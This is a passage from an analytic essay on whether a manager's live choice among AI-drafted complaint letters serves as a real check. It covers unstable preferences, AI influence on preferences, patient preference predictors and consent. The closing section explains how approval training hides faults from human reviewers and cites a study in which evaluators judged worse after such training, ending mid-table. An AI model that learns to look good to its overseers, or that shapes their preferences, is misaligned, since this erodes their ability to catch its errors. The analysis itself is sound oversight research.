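Double counting may be a bigger problem with approval training than with risk scores, which don't depend on what impresses judges. If the manager chooses the warmest letter because it sounds sincere, they may be giving extra weight to a quality that training has already rewarded. The broken lift in the customer's building is a safer reason to reject a draft that offers a Friday collection, because the annotators didn't know about the lift.

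## Preferences that change between training and the decision

Even when a manager has no private facts, their live choice can be useful if preferences have changed since the developer collected the training data. However, people sometimes answer the same question differently when their preferences haven't changed.

### Five explanations for a different answer

Suppose the manager preferred a warm reply to a plain one in March, but picks the plain one from a very similar pair in November. At least five things could have happened, and the record of picks would look the same in every case:

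- The manager's taste changed. After hundreds of letters that begin "We are so deeply sorry", the manager is tired of them.
- The manager's values changed. The manager now thinks it is dishonest for the shop to apologise for the delivery company's mistakes.
- The manager learned something. Customers have said that long apologies annoy them. The manager's aim is still a satisfied customer.
- The manager formed the preference on the spot. The drafts raised a question the manager had never considered, such as whether to name the delivery company.
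- The answer was noise. The manager was in a hurry and might have picked the other draft an hour later.

Some of the data developers train on is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference. For example, one person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100.

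In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like misreadings, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to large inconsistencies in ratings, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted each case.

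### The kidney-allocation studies

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines how people's answers to a serious moral question change over time. Members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

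Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual answer, depending on the pair. Coin tosses would give only about 34% to 38%, because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often. So for the least stable pairs, the rate was more than half what random answers would give.

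People were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly split, when they considered many facts, and when they took longer to decide.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

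| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Used few facts and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Steady | Different | 49 | Used more facts at first, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Used many facts and changed their weights little |
| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Used many facts and changed their weights a lot |

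The 153 people who were unstable on both measures were the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model predicted every group less accurately.

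Predictions for the least stable group also got worse with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones, its errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. The paper's regressions suggest an increase of only a few percentage points, but the study lasted no more than about two weeks, and changes over a year could be much larger. However, transplant doctors might be more consistent than laypeople judging hypothetical patients.

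*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, had already found similar instability. The researchers asked groups of 30 and 82 people kidney-allocation questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual one. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, 1% or less did in the larger group. That group also had to confirm each choice, and people changed it less than 2% of the time, so they rarely saw their choices as mistakes when they made them.

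Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither when someone's answers change. They argue that it depends on why the answers changed, and that choices alone don't reveal the reason.

### Criteria that form while people look

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people forming preferences as they looked at AI outputs. They asked nine software practitioners to build automatic checks for a language model's work. In most cases, the model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets. The participants set criteria for a good answer and graded a sample of answers as good or bad. The system then selected the checks that best matched their grades.

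The participants' criteria changed as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad answers they hadn't expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they had already set. For example, two people first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags such as #Nike, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

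People need criteria to grade outputs, but work out those criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. An approval score trained on those grades would reflect a standard the participant no longer held.

Nine people are too few to show how common criteria drift is, and the study didn't test whether the later criteria were better. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have understood the task better, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do.

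Criteria drift weakens the redundancy argument, because training can't apply a criterion the manager doesn't have yet. But annotators also form preferences by looking at outputs, so a reward model can learn reactions that most people share. It is more likely to miss reactions particular to this manager, or reactions to a kind of draft the annotators never saw.

### The value of choosing later

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) formally explains why someone might want to put off a choice. In its model, a person first picks a menu and later picks one option from it. Someone who knows exactly what they will want can judge a menu by its best option, so adding anything worse makes no difference. But a person who is unsure whether they will want a warm or a plain letter may strictly prefer a menu with both to a menu with either one alone.

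Kreps's theorem applies to people whose rankings of menus meet two conditions. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains. And if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has gained other options. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

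the sum, over those tastes, of the worth of the best option on the menu under that taste.

Suppose the manager must decide on Monday whether to send a warm or a plain letter on Friday. The manager is equally likely to prefer either by then. The letter is worth 10 if it matches the manager's taste on Friday and 2 if it doesn't. Committing on Monday is worth 6 on average, while waiting until Friday is worth 10.

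If the manager is 95% sure of preferring the plain letter, committing to it is worth 9.6, so the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to 0.4. If reading both drafts on Friday takes effort worth 0.5, the manager should commit on Monday. The advantage of waiting in this example is 8 times the chance that the prediction is wrong, minus the value of the effort spent choosing.

The theorem doesn't show that tastes are likely to change, or that a later taste deserves more respect than an earlier one. Some people also prefer to restrict their future choices. A dieter, for example, may not want cake in the house. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, which extends Kreps's analysis, allows for this preference for commitment.

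The example also assumes that the manager chooses correctly on Friday. If the manager picks the wrong letter with probability q, waiting is worth 10 − 8q. As in the off-switch game, the more accurate the prediction is, the more accurate the person must be for waiting to be better. If the prediction is right 95% of the time, waiting is better only if the manager is right more than 95% of the time, even if choosing takes no time or effort.

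That may be difficult when the options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

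If nobody's preferences changed in those three days and every mismatch was a reversal, 68% agreement implies that each answer was wrong about 20% of the time. In the letter example, a manager with that error rate would get 8.4 by waiting, compared with 9.6 by following the 95% prediction. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference.

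### Updating the proposer instead

A developer could respond to changing preferences by updating the proposer regularly. Suppose the manager's taste has a 2% chance of changing each month. With yearly updates, the chance that the prediction is out of date averages about 11%, and a live choice between the letters is worth about 0.9. With monthly updates, the chance falls to about 1% and the live choice is worth 0.08. Frequent updates can therefore replace most live choices if taste changes gradually.

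Updating can also take little data and computation. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) represent a person's taste as a combination of attributes such as "emotional" and "concise". They estimate the combination from 50 to 100 of the person's past choices and use it to steer a language model as it writes, without retraining the model. With 50 examples, their method predicted about 70% of a person's choices, more than a conventional reward model did with 500. However, they tested it mostly on simulated users and on only six real people.

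But updates need fresh evidence of what the manager wants, and live choices are an obvious source. A manager who answers ten complaints a day would supply 50 examples in a week. Christiano's counterfactual loop, which consults a person rarely and at random, would refer about 20 complaints a year, so collecting 50 examples would take two and a half years.

The proposer might instead infer the change from the manager's messages. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated users in *HorizonBench*. They first followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to see how often events change preferences. Each person rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may have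 been noise.

The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job without saying that her preference has changed. A model must choose among five responses, one of which may fit her old preference.

The best of 25 leading models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When models were wrong about a changed preference, all 25 chose the outdated response more often than if their errors had been evenly spread. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. So these two mainly had trouble working out the new preference, not finding the relevant conversations.

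The researchers made the test hard by keeping only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations. An AI system also invented each new preference, and a real chief executive might still enjoy philosophical questions. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence that models reason badly about people. But inference can't always replace asking, because a life event may not determine what someone will want next.

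Remembering more about a person doesn't reliably help either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared responses written with and without access to facts about them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the response that used those facts 38.7% of the time and the one that didn't 41.9% of the time. The rest of the time, they saw little difference.

Updating is also less useful for preferences that form on the spot. If a manager has never considered whether to name the delivery company, the proposer has no past choices on the subject to learn from. Once the manager has decided a few such cases, the proposer can start to predict the rest.

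### When the change is only tiredness

Apparent changes of preference may also come from fatigue. In the kidney study, the two groups with steady answers used fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been saving mental effort. If so, an AI system should follow their earlier answers, given when they were still considering everything. But people often start with complicated rules and simplify them as they learn what matters to them, in which case the later answers would be the better guide.

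The timing is some evidence against ordinary tiredness, because a session took about 22 minutes and people had two days to recover before the next one. However, they could have become more and more bored with the task.

The two groups with unsteady answers are also hard to interpret. They may not have formed clear preferences yet, in which case the researchers suggest giving them more cases and waiting for their views to settle. Or they may prefer to think through each case separately. An AI system could then follow their current views while pointing out inconsistencies.

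A shop could check for fatigue by comparing the manager's choices at different times of day. If the manager rejects warm letters only late in the afternoon, the morning choices are probably a better guide to the shop's policy, and a prediction based on them could be better than the live choice. If the manager rejects warm letters in the morning too, fatigue is a less likely explanation.

### When the AI caused the change

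Even a real and lasting change in preferences can be a poor reason to trust the live choice, because the AI system may have caused it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models people whose preferences depend partly on what an AI system does to them.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he values the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of these values will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. After he is converted, Bob sincerely approves of what the system shows him.

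A live choice has the same weakness. Suppose a year of effusive drafts has led the manager to find plain letters cold. The manager now picks the effusive draft, and the record shows that a person approved it. The choice reflects what the manager currently wants, but it can't show whether the proposer produced that preference, so it doesn't check the proposer's influence.

Following people's original preferences isn't a general solution. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. Retraining might not help, because he could say again that he wants more conspiracy theories. Following original preferences can also lead to regret. Derek, another of the paper's characters, dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then stay one, even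 though he was unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system that can influence people, including satisfying their original, current or final preferences. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence people might not want, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would be at least as well off by their own standards as without the system. That rules out showing Bob any conspiracy theories, but it also rules out some changes a person might later be grateful for.

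Experiments have found that AI systems can change people's preferences and values, at least for a while. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the changes persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with three AI systems temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, although the conversations didn't explicitly mention values. The researchers point out that even a brief shift can matter if it happens during a decision.

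People can also develop a preference for something they didn't choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next conversation, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. But they made this choice right after the first conversation, so the effect may have been short-lived.

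These experiments studied conversations, and choosing among drafts may affect people less, but seeing many drafts could still change a manager's taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which generative AI improved individual creative work but made the results less diverse, and argues that this reshapes shared standards of quality. The participants who relaxed their proper-noun rule after seeing a model's answers may be a small example.

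Some influence is harmless. The proposer might explain why plain letters lead to fewer follow-up complaints, and the manager might check the figures and agree. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, but they don't treat every departure from that course as bad. Education and therapy, for example, are supposed to change people.

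### Which changes justify a live choice

A change in the manager's values since training is a good reason to have the manager choose among the AI's proposals. Past approvals can't show that the manager now considers an apology dishonest, and the manager may never have had an occasion to say so. Someone with authority over the shop's policy should also decide whether to return to its earlier standard. An earlier preference deserves more weight when it comes from a patient who can no longer choose, but the manager is still at work and can make the decision.

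If the manager's taste has changed since training, choosing among the proposals is justified only until the proposer learns the new taste, and only if the difference is worth the time it takes to choose. If the manager has new information, choosing is justified as long as the proposer lacks it. Some preferences form only when the manager sees the options, so the manager has to see them, but should check that the preference doesn't depend on how the drafts are worded or ordered. Random variation and tiredness are reasons to rely on the manager's earlier, more careful choices instead.

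A shop can estimate how much of the manager's inconsistency is noise by having the manager repeat some choices on the same day and again months later. Suppose the manager's answers disagree 20% of the time on the same day and 35% of the time after six months. If preferences don't change within a day and mistakes are random, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong, and about 25% of the manager's preferences have changed in six months. In the letter example, a live choice would be worth 9.1, compared with 8 for a perfect record of the old preferences. If disagreement were still 20% after six months, the old record would be worth 10, and the manager would do better to follow it.

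The same test doesn't show whether the manager's values or tastes have changed, so the shop should sometimes ask the manager for a reason as well as a choice. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons for this purpose. If the manager answers "We shouldn't apologise for the courier", that is a policy the manager can defend or reconsider. The answer "I'm sick of these" expresses a taste, which the proposer can learn.

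The manager's reasons are less helpful for detecting the proposer's influence, because the manager may have learned them from the proposer too. To detect it, the shop needs some judgement the proposer hasn't shaped. It could ask another manager, who writes replies without AI, to judge some of the same drafts. It could also have the first manager write down a standard before using the system, then compare later choices with it. If only the manager who uses the proposer has come to prefer effusive letters, that manager's approval is weak evidence that the letters are good.

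## Whether a predicted choice can stand in for an actual one

The reasons given so far for asking the manager all depend on the proposer not knowing something, such as that the lift is broken or that the manager's values have changed. Suppose instead that the proposer knows which of the four letters the manager would pick and sends it without asking. The customer receives the same apology either way, so by the earlier formula, asking the manager gains nothing.

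A choice can reveal what someone wants, but it can also authorise something, which means changing what other people may do or what they owe. Suppose the shop owes the customer a £400 refund and would rather give her £300 in store credit. Its AI system correctly predicts that she would accept, because she wants chairs from the shop and hates waiting for bank transfers. If the shop offers the credit and she accepts, she gives up her right to the refund. But if the shop just sends the credit, she can still demand her £400, because she hasn't agreed to anything, even though the prediction was correct.

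### Hypothetical agreement

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. He was responding to John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice on the grounds that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. When people actually make a contract, that fact is a reason to hold them to it, even if one of them misjudged their own interests. If they merely would have made it, only the reasons they would have had for agreeing can justify holding them to it.

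In Dworkin's example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because she knows she is about to win. The first player can say that the second would have agreed to this rule before the game, but that only points out that the rule is fair and sensible, which she is free to dispute. If she would have agreed only because she was desperate to play, her hypothetical agreement counts for nothing, and she was lucky that nobody asked her beforehand.

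In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example is a weaker objection to relying on a perfect predictor, which would predict what the owner would say on Wednesday.

Dworkin gives more weight to predictions about what someone would choose in the present. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify the transfusion. The man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented at that time and in those circumstances.

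Taken literally, the same reasoning applies to a conscious patient. If the doctor correctly predicts that she would consent, her will is inclined towards the transfusion just as much as the unconscious man's. Yet most people would object if the doctor went ahead without asking her. The difference seems to be that the doctor could easily have given her a choice, which was impossible with the unconscious man.

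### Why people want to choose

T. M. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1988) gives three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. The most obvious is that people usually choose things they will like, which Scanlon calls the predictive value of choice. A diner who orders her own meal will probably enjoy it. But this value depends on the conditions, such as whether she is drunk, and on how good the alternatives to choosing for herself are. If her friends know the cuisine and she doesn't, she may get a better meal by letting them order. A perfect prediction of her order would get her the same meal as ordering, so asking her would add no predictive value.

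Choices also have demonstrative value, because they show something about the person who makes them. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present, even though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it herself, because the present is supposed to reflect his thoughts about her. If a machine predicted his choice and bought the same thing, the present would lose much of that meaning. Sometimes people would rather their choice not show anything. Someone who has to hire either a friend or a stranger, for example, may prefer to let somebody else decide.

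Finally, choices have symbolic value where people normally decide for themselves, because taking the decision away from someone suggests they aren't competent to make it. In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. They might feel the same even if they would have picked the same clothes.

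These values explain what the conscious patient loses, but they matter much less in the furniture shop. Few managers want an apology for a cracked table to express their personality. The customer may care more, since an apology means less to her if nobody at the shop has thought about her complaint. The manager would also have reason to resent the arrangement if the company let every other branch manager choose.

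The loss can be serious when the stakes are higher. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka considers people such as judges and doctors, whose roles give them obligations to the people they decide about. Susienka argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading the dignity of everyone involved, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. This argument is much stronger for keeping a human judge than for having a human choose between two polite letters.

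### The case for getting what one would have chosen

The opposing view is that people should get what they would have chosen, and that asking them matters only as a way to find out what that is. So if two arrangements always produce the same letters, the shop should prefer the one that doesn't interrupt the manager ten times a day.

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman went further in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), making a case for handing one's decisions to someone who decides better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a person whom this would tempt. She has had many relationships without finding anyone to marry, and has tried many jobs without finding one that feels right. She has good reason to think that experts would choose a partner and a career better than she can, so she would plausibly welcome their doing so.

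Predicting a person's choices perfectly is different from making better choices for them. If a woman keeps choosing unsuitable partners, a perfect predictor would choose another unsuitable partner for her, because she would have done the same. Experts are useful because they would overrule her. Anyone who wants to replace live choices therefore has to decide whether the substitute should copy the person's mistakes or correct them.

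The example is also persuasive partly because she welcomes the arrangement. If the experts correctly predicted that she would welcome it and arranged her marriage without asking, she would have a serious complaint. Outsourcing the choice is therefore compatible with the need for authorisation, as long as the person actually chooses to outsource it.

The manager could do the same by telling the system to send its predicted pick whenever a complaint involves less than £50. If 150 of the shop's 200 monthly complaints are that small, one actual choice covers 150 predicted ones each month, and the manager still decides the other 50 individually. The authorisation lasts as long as the manager understands what it covers and can withdraw it. A business could authorise Christiano's counterfactual loop the same way.

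Slater (2025) says in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that one argument for replacing ordinary legislatures with specialised ones would, if it worked, also support handing decisions to advanced AI. Slater objects that this argument leaves out authorisation, because a society governs itself only if it authorises certain decisions.

### Patients who cannot choose

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when someone must make a key decision about their treatment. If the patient left no instructions, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions can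 help answer the question, but they don't show that the moral claim is right.

Surrogates, even close relatives, rarely predict a patient's treatment preferences with more than 68% accuracy, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Because surrogates are often wrong, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then use a patient's characteristics to predict what they would want.

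*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version of the predictor tailored to the individual patient. A developer would take a general language model and train it further on one person's emails, blog posts, earlier treatment decisions and similar material. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what that person would want. Rid and Wendler are among the paper's co-authors.

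Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor based on machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model was 70.6% accurate.

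If surrogates are right 68% of the time, a predictor that is right 70.6% of the time would correctly predict the choices of about 26 more patients in every 1,000, and still get about 294 wrong. The two accuracy rates come from different studies, so the comparison with partners is better evidence that the predictor helps. How much it helps also depends on how divided people are. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a rule that assumed everyone did would be right 65% of the time.

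The result doesn't directly test training a language model on someone's writings, because Starke and colleagues used survey answers and other methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues' reply to their critics, also cites the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and suggests that accuracy like theirs, around 85%, would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people gave the same answer twice 80% of the time, the twins would match 68% of their answers.

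### The dispute over predicting patients' preferences

The main objection to the population-level predictor is that it relies on group statistics, which would be a problem even if it were accurate. Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024) compares this to sentencing people the same way. A judge should consider what makes this particular offender likely to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. Likewise, a doctor should consider what leads this patient to want or refuse resuscitation, not how often people of the same race refuse it.

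Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to answer this objection, since it would draw on the patient's own words. Sharadin accepts that it might meet the objection but raises other problems. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and it isn't clear why that should make them good at predicting medical preferences. Their answers can also change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, so a doctor who rephrased it might get a different prediction.

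Sharadin's most serious worry is that a system rewarded only for accuracy can succeed by making people easier to predict, which is the problem of influence from the previous section. This problem is more pressing for the manager, who reads the proposer's letters every day, than for a patient who is already unconscious, whose wishes the system can no longer change.

In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept that question wording affects language models, but point out that it also affects human surrogates. They recommend giving hypothetical cases to people who can still decide for themselves, then comparing these people's answers with the predictions of both surrogates and models. They also deny that a predictor must understand a patient's reasons. It helps to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody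 knows why he would.

This is a good reply to the technical objections, because surrogates are the realistic alternative and they aren't very accurate. But no test can fully confirm a prediction about a real patient, because the patient may die, or may recover with different views because of the illness.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for the personalised predictor. Suppose a car crash leaves Alice unconscious, with brain damage and permanent paralysis. If she recently messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than living like this on a machine, her family can read the message and doesn't need the predictor. If her messages contain nothing relevant, the predictor will still give an answer, based on patterns among other people. The objection to the population-level version then applies again, and the family may mistake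 the answer for Alice's own view.

In the most realistic case, the evidence is mixed. Alice may have repeated her church's teaching against withdrawing life support for years, then told a friend that she had begun to doubt it. Marchegiani expects a model trained on all her messages to favour the older view because it appears more often. The proposed alternative is a search tool that shows Alice's statements on both sides, with dates and sources, and leaves her family and doctors to interpret them. Its main disadvantage is that the family might read messages she never wanted them to see.

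The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want or refuse life support, and five of her remarks are each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would want it. Together, they raise the chance of refusal to 88% if they are independent. A predictor might combine such clues better than a grieving family reading a list. However, the remarks probably aren't independent, and a predictor that counted the same opinion five times would overestimate that chance.

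The journal accepted Earp and colleagues' reply two months before another journal accepted Marchegiani's article, so the reply doesn't answer the dilemma directly. But it suggests that a predictor could give reasons, for example by citing an email in which the patient described a friend's father after a stroke. The family can't tell whether that reason is real unless they can check the email, and if they can, the predictor serves much the same purpose as Marchegiani's search tool.

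Both sides also need to decide what to predict. Earp and colleagues say the aim is to predict the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than the literal choice the patient would make. Their example is someone who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. The tests they recommend don't measure fit with deeper values, because they compare predictions with what people say they would choose. A predictor could score well by predicting that this patient would refuse the drug.

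*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German doctors, relates such disagreements to two ideas of autonomy. One is sovereignty, which means forming and expressing a decision oneself. Neither a prediction nor a surrogate can provide that. The other is authenticity, which means that treatment fits the patient's own preferences, and a better prediction helps with this. The philosopher David Enoch similarly distinguishes sovereignty from non-alienation, which is roughly living in line with one's deep commitments. For an unconscious patient, only authenticity is possible, and a good predictor may be the best way to achieve it.

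### Choosers who can be asked

The manager can have both a predicted choice and an actual one. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues from cases in which people can still choose that prediction doesn't respect autonomy at all. As *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument, if acting on a correct prediction were enough to respect autonomy, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the patient would have preferred it. Annoni concludes that respect for autonomy requires the patient's actual and explicit consent.

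Earp and colleagues reply that this objection would also make it wrong to give unconscious people emergency treatment. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that acting on a patient's earlier values is better than ignoring them. But they agree about the placebo, because a competent patient's current choice overrides any prediction. So even the predictor's leading defenders don't propose using it instead of asking someone who can answer.

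A prediction can still make it easier to ask people what they want. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal in which a predictor would fill in a person's advance instructions while the person is well, and the person could then edit and approve them. The predicted choices would become actual ones, provided the person reviewed them rather than just signing.

In the 2013 essay, Scanlon asks how much more. Someone in a hurry clicks "Agree" on a software licence without reading it, then wonders whether it assigned half their income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks the click can bind them to terms they did not knowingly accept. If a gym announces that it is closing and will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April, it may give away the racquet of a member who read the notice and forgot. The member never decided to give up the racquet, but had a fair chance to keep it.

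For Scanlon, it matters mainly whether people *had* a choice under good enough conditions, and less whether they consciously made one. A climber who signs a waiver without reading it may still be bound by it if he should have understood what it was. But people can't be expected to foresee that a software licence would take half their income. When the stakes are that high, only explicit and informed agreement protects people well enough.

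By this standard, a manager who approves a letter without reading it authorises roughly what they should have expected it to contain. If the manager glances at the top draft and clicks approve, the shop can fairly treat an ordinary refund as authorised, but the click is a poor reason to say the manager also agreed to a promise of free furniture for life.

For a choice to authorise more than that, the manager has to understand the options. Four letters of 200 words take over three minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a manager who clicks after ten seconds has read about 40 of the 800 words. The options must also include a real alternative. If all four letters offer store credit, picking one doesn't authorise the decision to withhold refunds. And the manager must be free to refuse. If the company disciplines managers who reject too many drafts, accepting one is little evidence that they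 agree with it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control if that person just quickly endorses what the machine proposes, as people may do out of habit.

Even a fully informed choice doesn't make the chosen option safe. A waiver affects whether an injured climber can complain, but not how secure the holds on the wall are. Scanlon treats the opportunity to avoid a danger as one form of protection and says we still have to ask whether it is enough. Suppose the manager carefully reads and approves a letter that tells the customer to glue the cracked leg and keep using the table. The manager has authority to make offers for the shop, but can't accept a risk of injury on the customer's behalf. The approval doesn't make the table any stronger, though it helps establish who at the shop is responsible if the glue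 fails.

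## Faults that approval training hides from the chooser

A manager who reads every letter carefully can still approve a bad one, because reading doesn't reveal every fault. A wrong customer name usually stands out, but a wrong deadline for returning the table reads just like the right one. The annotators whose comparisons trained the proposer would mostly have marked down the wrong name and overlooked the wrong deadline. Approval training therefore removes many of the faults the manager would have caught, but few of those the manager would have missed. This is the most serious objection to treating a live choice as a check.

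### A better proposer and a weaker check

Suppose an untrained proposer writes 100 letters. Five have a fault people usually notice, and another five have a hidden fault people usually miss. The manager catches 90% of the noticeable faults and 10% of the hidden ones. Approval training then removes 95% of the noticeable faults and none of the hidden ones.

| Per 100 letters | Before training | After training |
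|---|---|---|
| Noticeable faults | 5 | 0.25 |
| Hidden faults | 5 | 5 |
| Faults the manager catches | 5 | 0.7 |
| Share of faults the manager catches | 50% | 14% |
| Faults that reach customers | 5 | 4.5 |

Customers are slightly better off, so the shop is right to use the trained proposer. But the manager used to stop five faulty letters in every hundred and now stops fewer than one. The low number of rejections could also give the shop false confidence. A manager who still assumed they caught half of all faults would conclude that about 0.7 faulty letters per hundred were getting through, when the true figure is 4.5.

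Training can also add hidden faults. If annotators liked precise letters, the proposer may learn to state a deadline even when it has no information about one. If hidden faults rose from 5 to 6 per hundred, 5.4 faulty letters would reach customers. That is more than before training, even though the proposer's total faults had fallen from 10 to 6.25.

Giving people more proposals to choose from makes things worse if they find the fault attractive. Suppose 5% of drafts promise a delivery date that nobody has confirmed, and the manager always prefers a draft with a firm date. A draft picked at random would promise an unconfirmed date 5% of the time. The manager's choice would do so 19% of the time with four independent drafts and 40% of the time with ten.

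### People who judged worse after the training

Wen and colleagues were the first to study systematically whether ordinary approval training has this effect on real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

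For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students who knew the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged work from before and after approval training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

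The reading task used two approval scores, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgements of arguments about these kinds of stories.

| Task and approval score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
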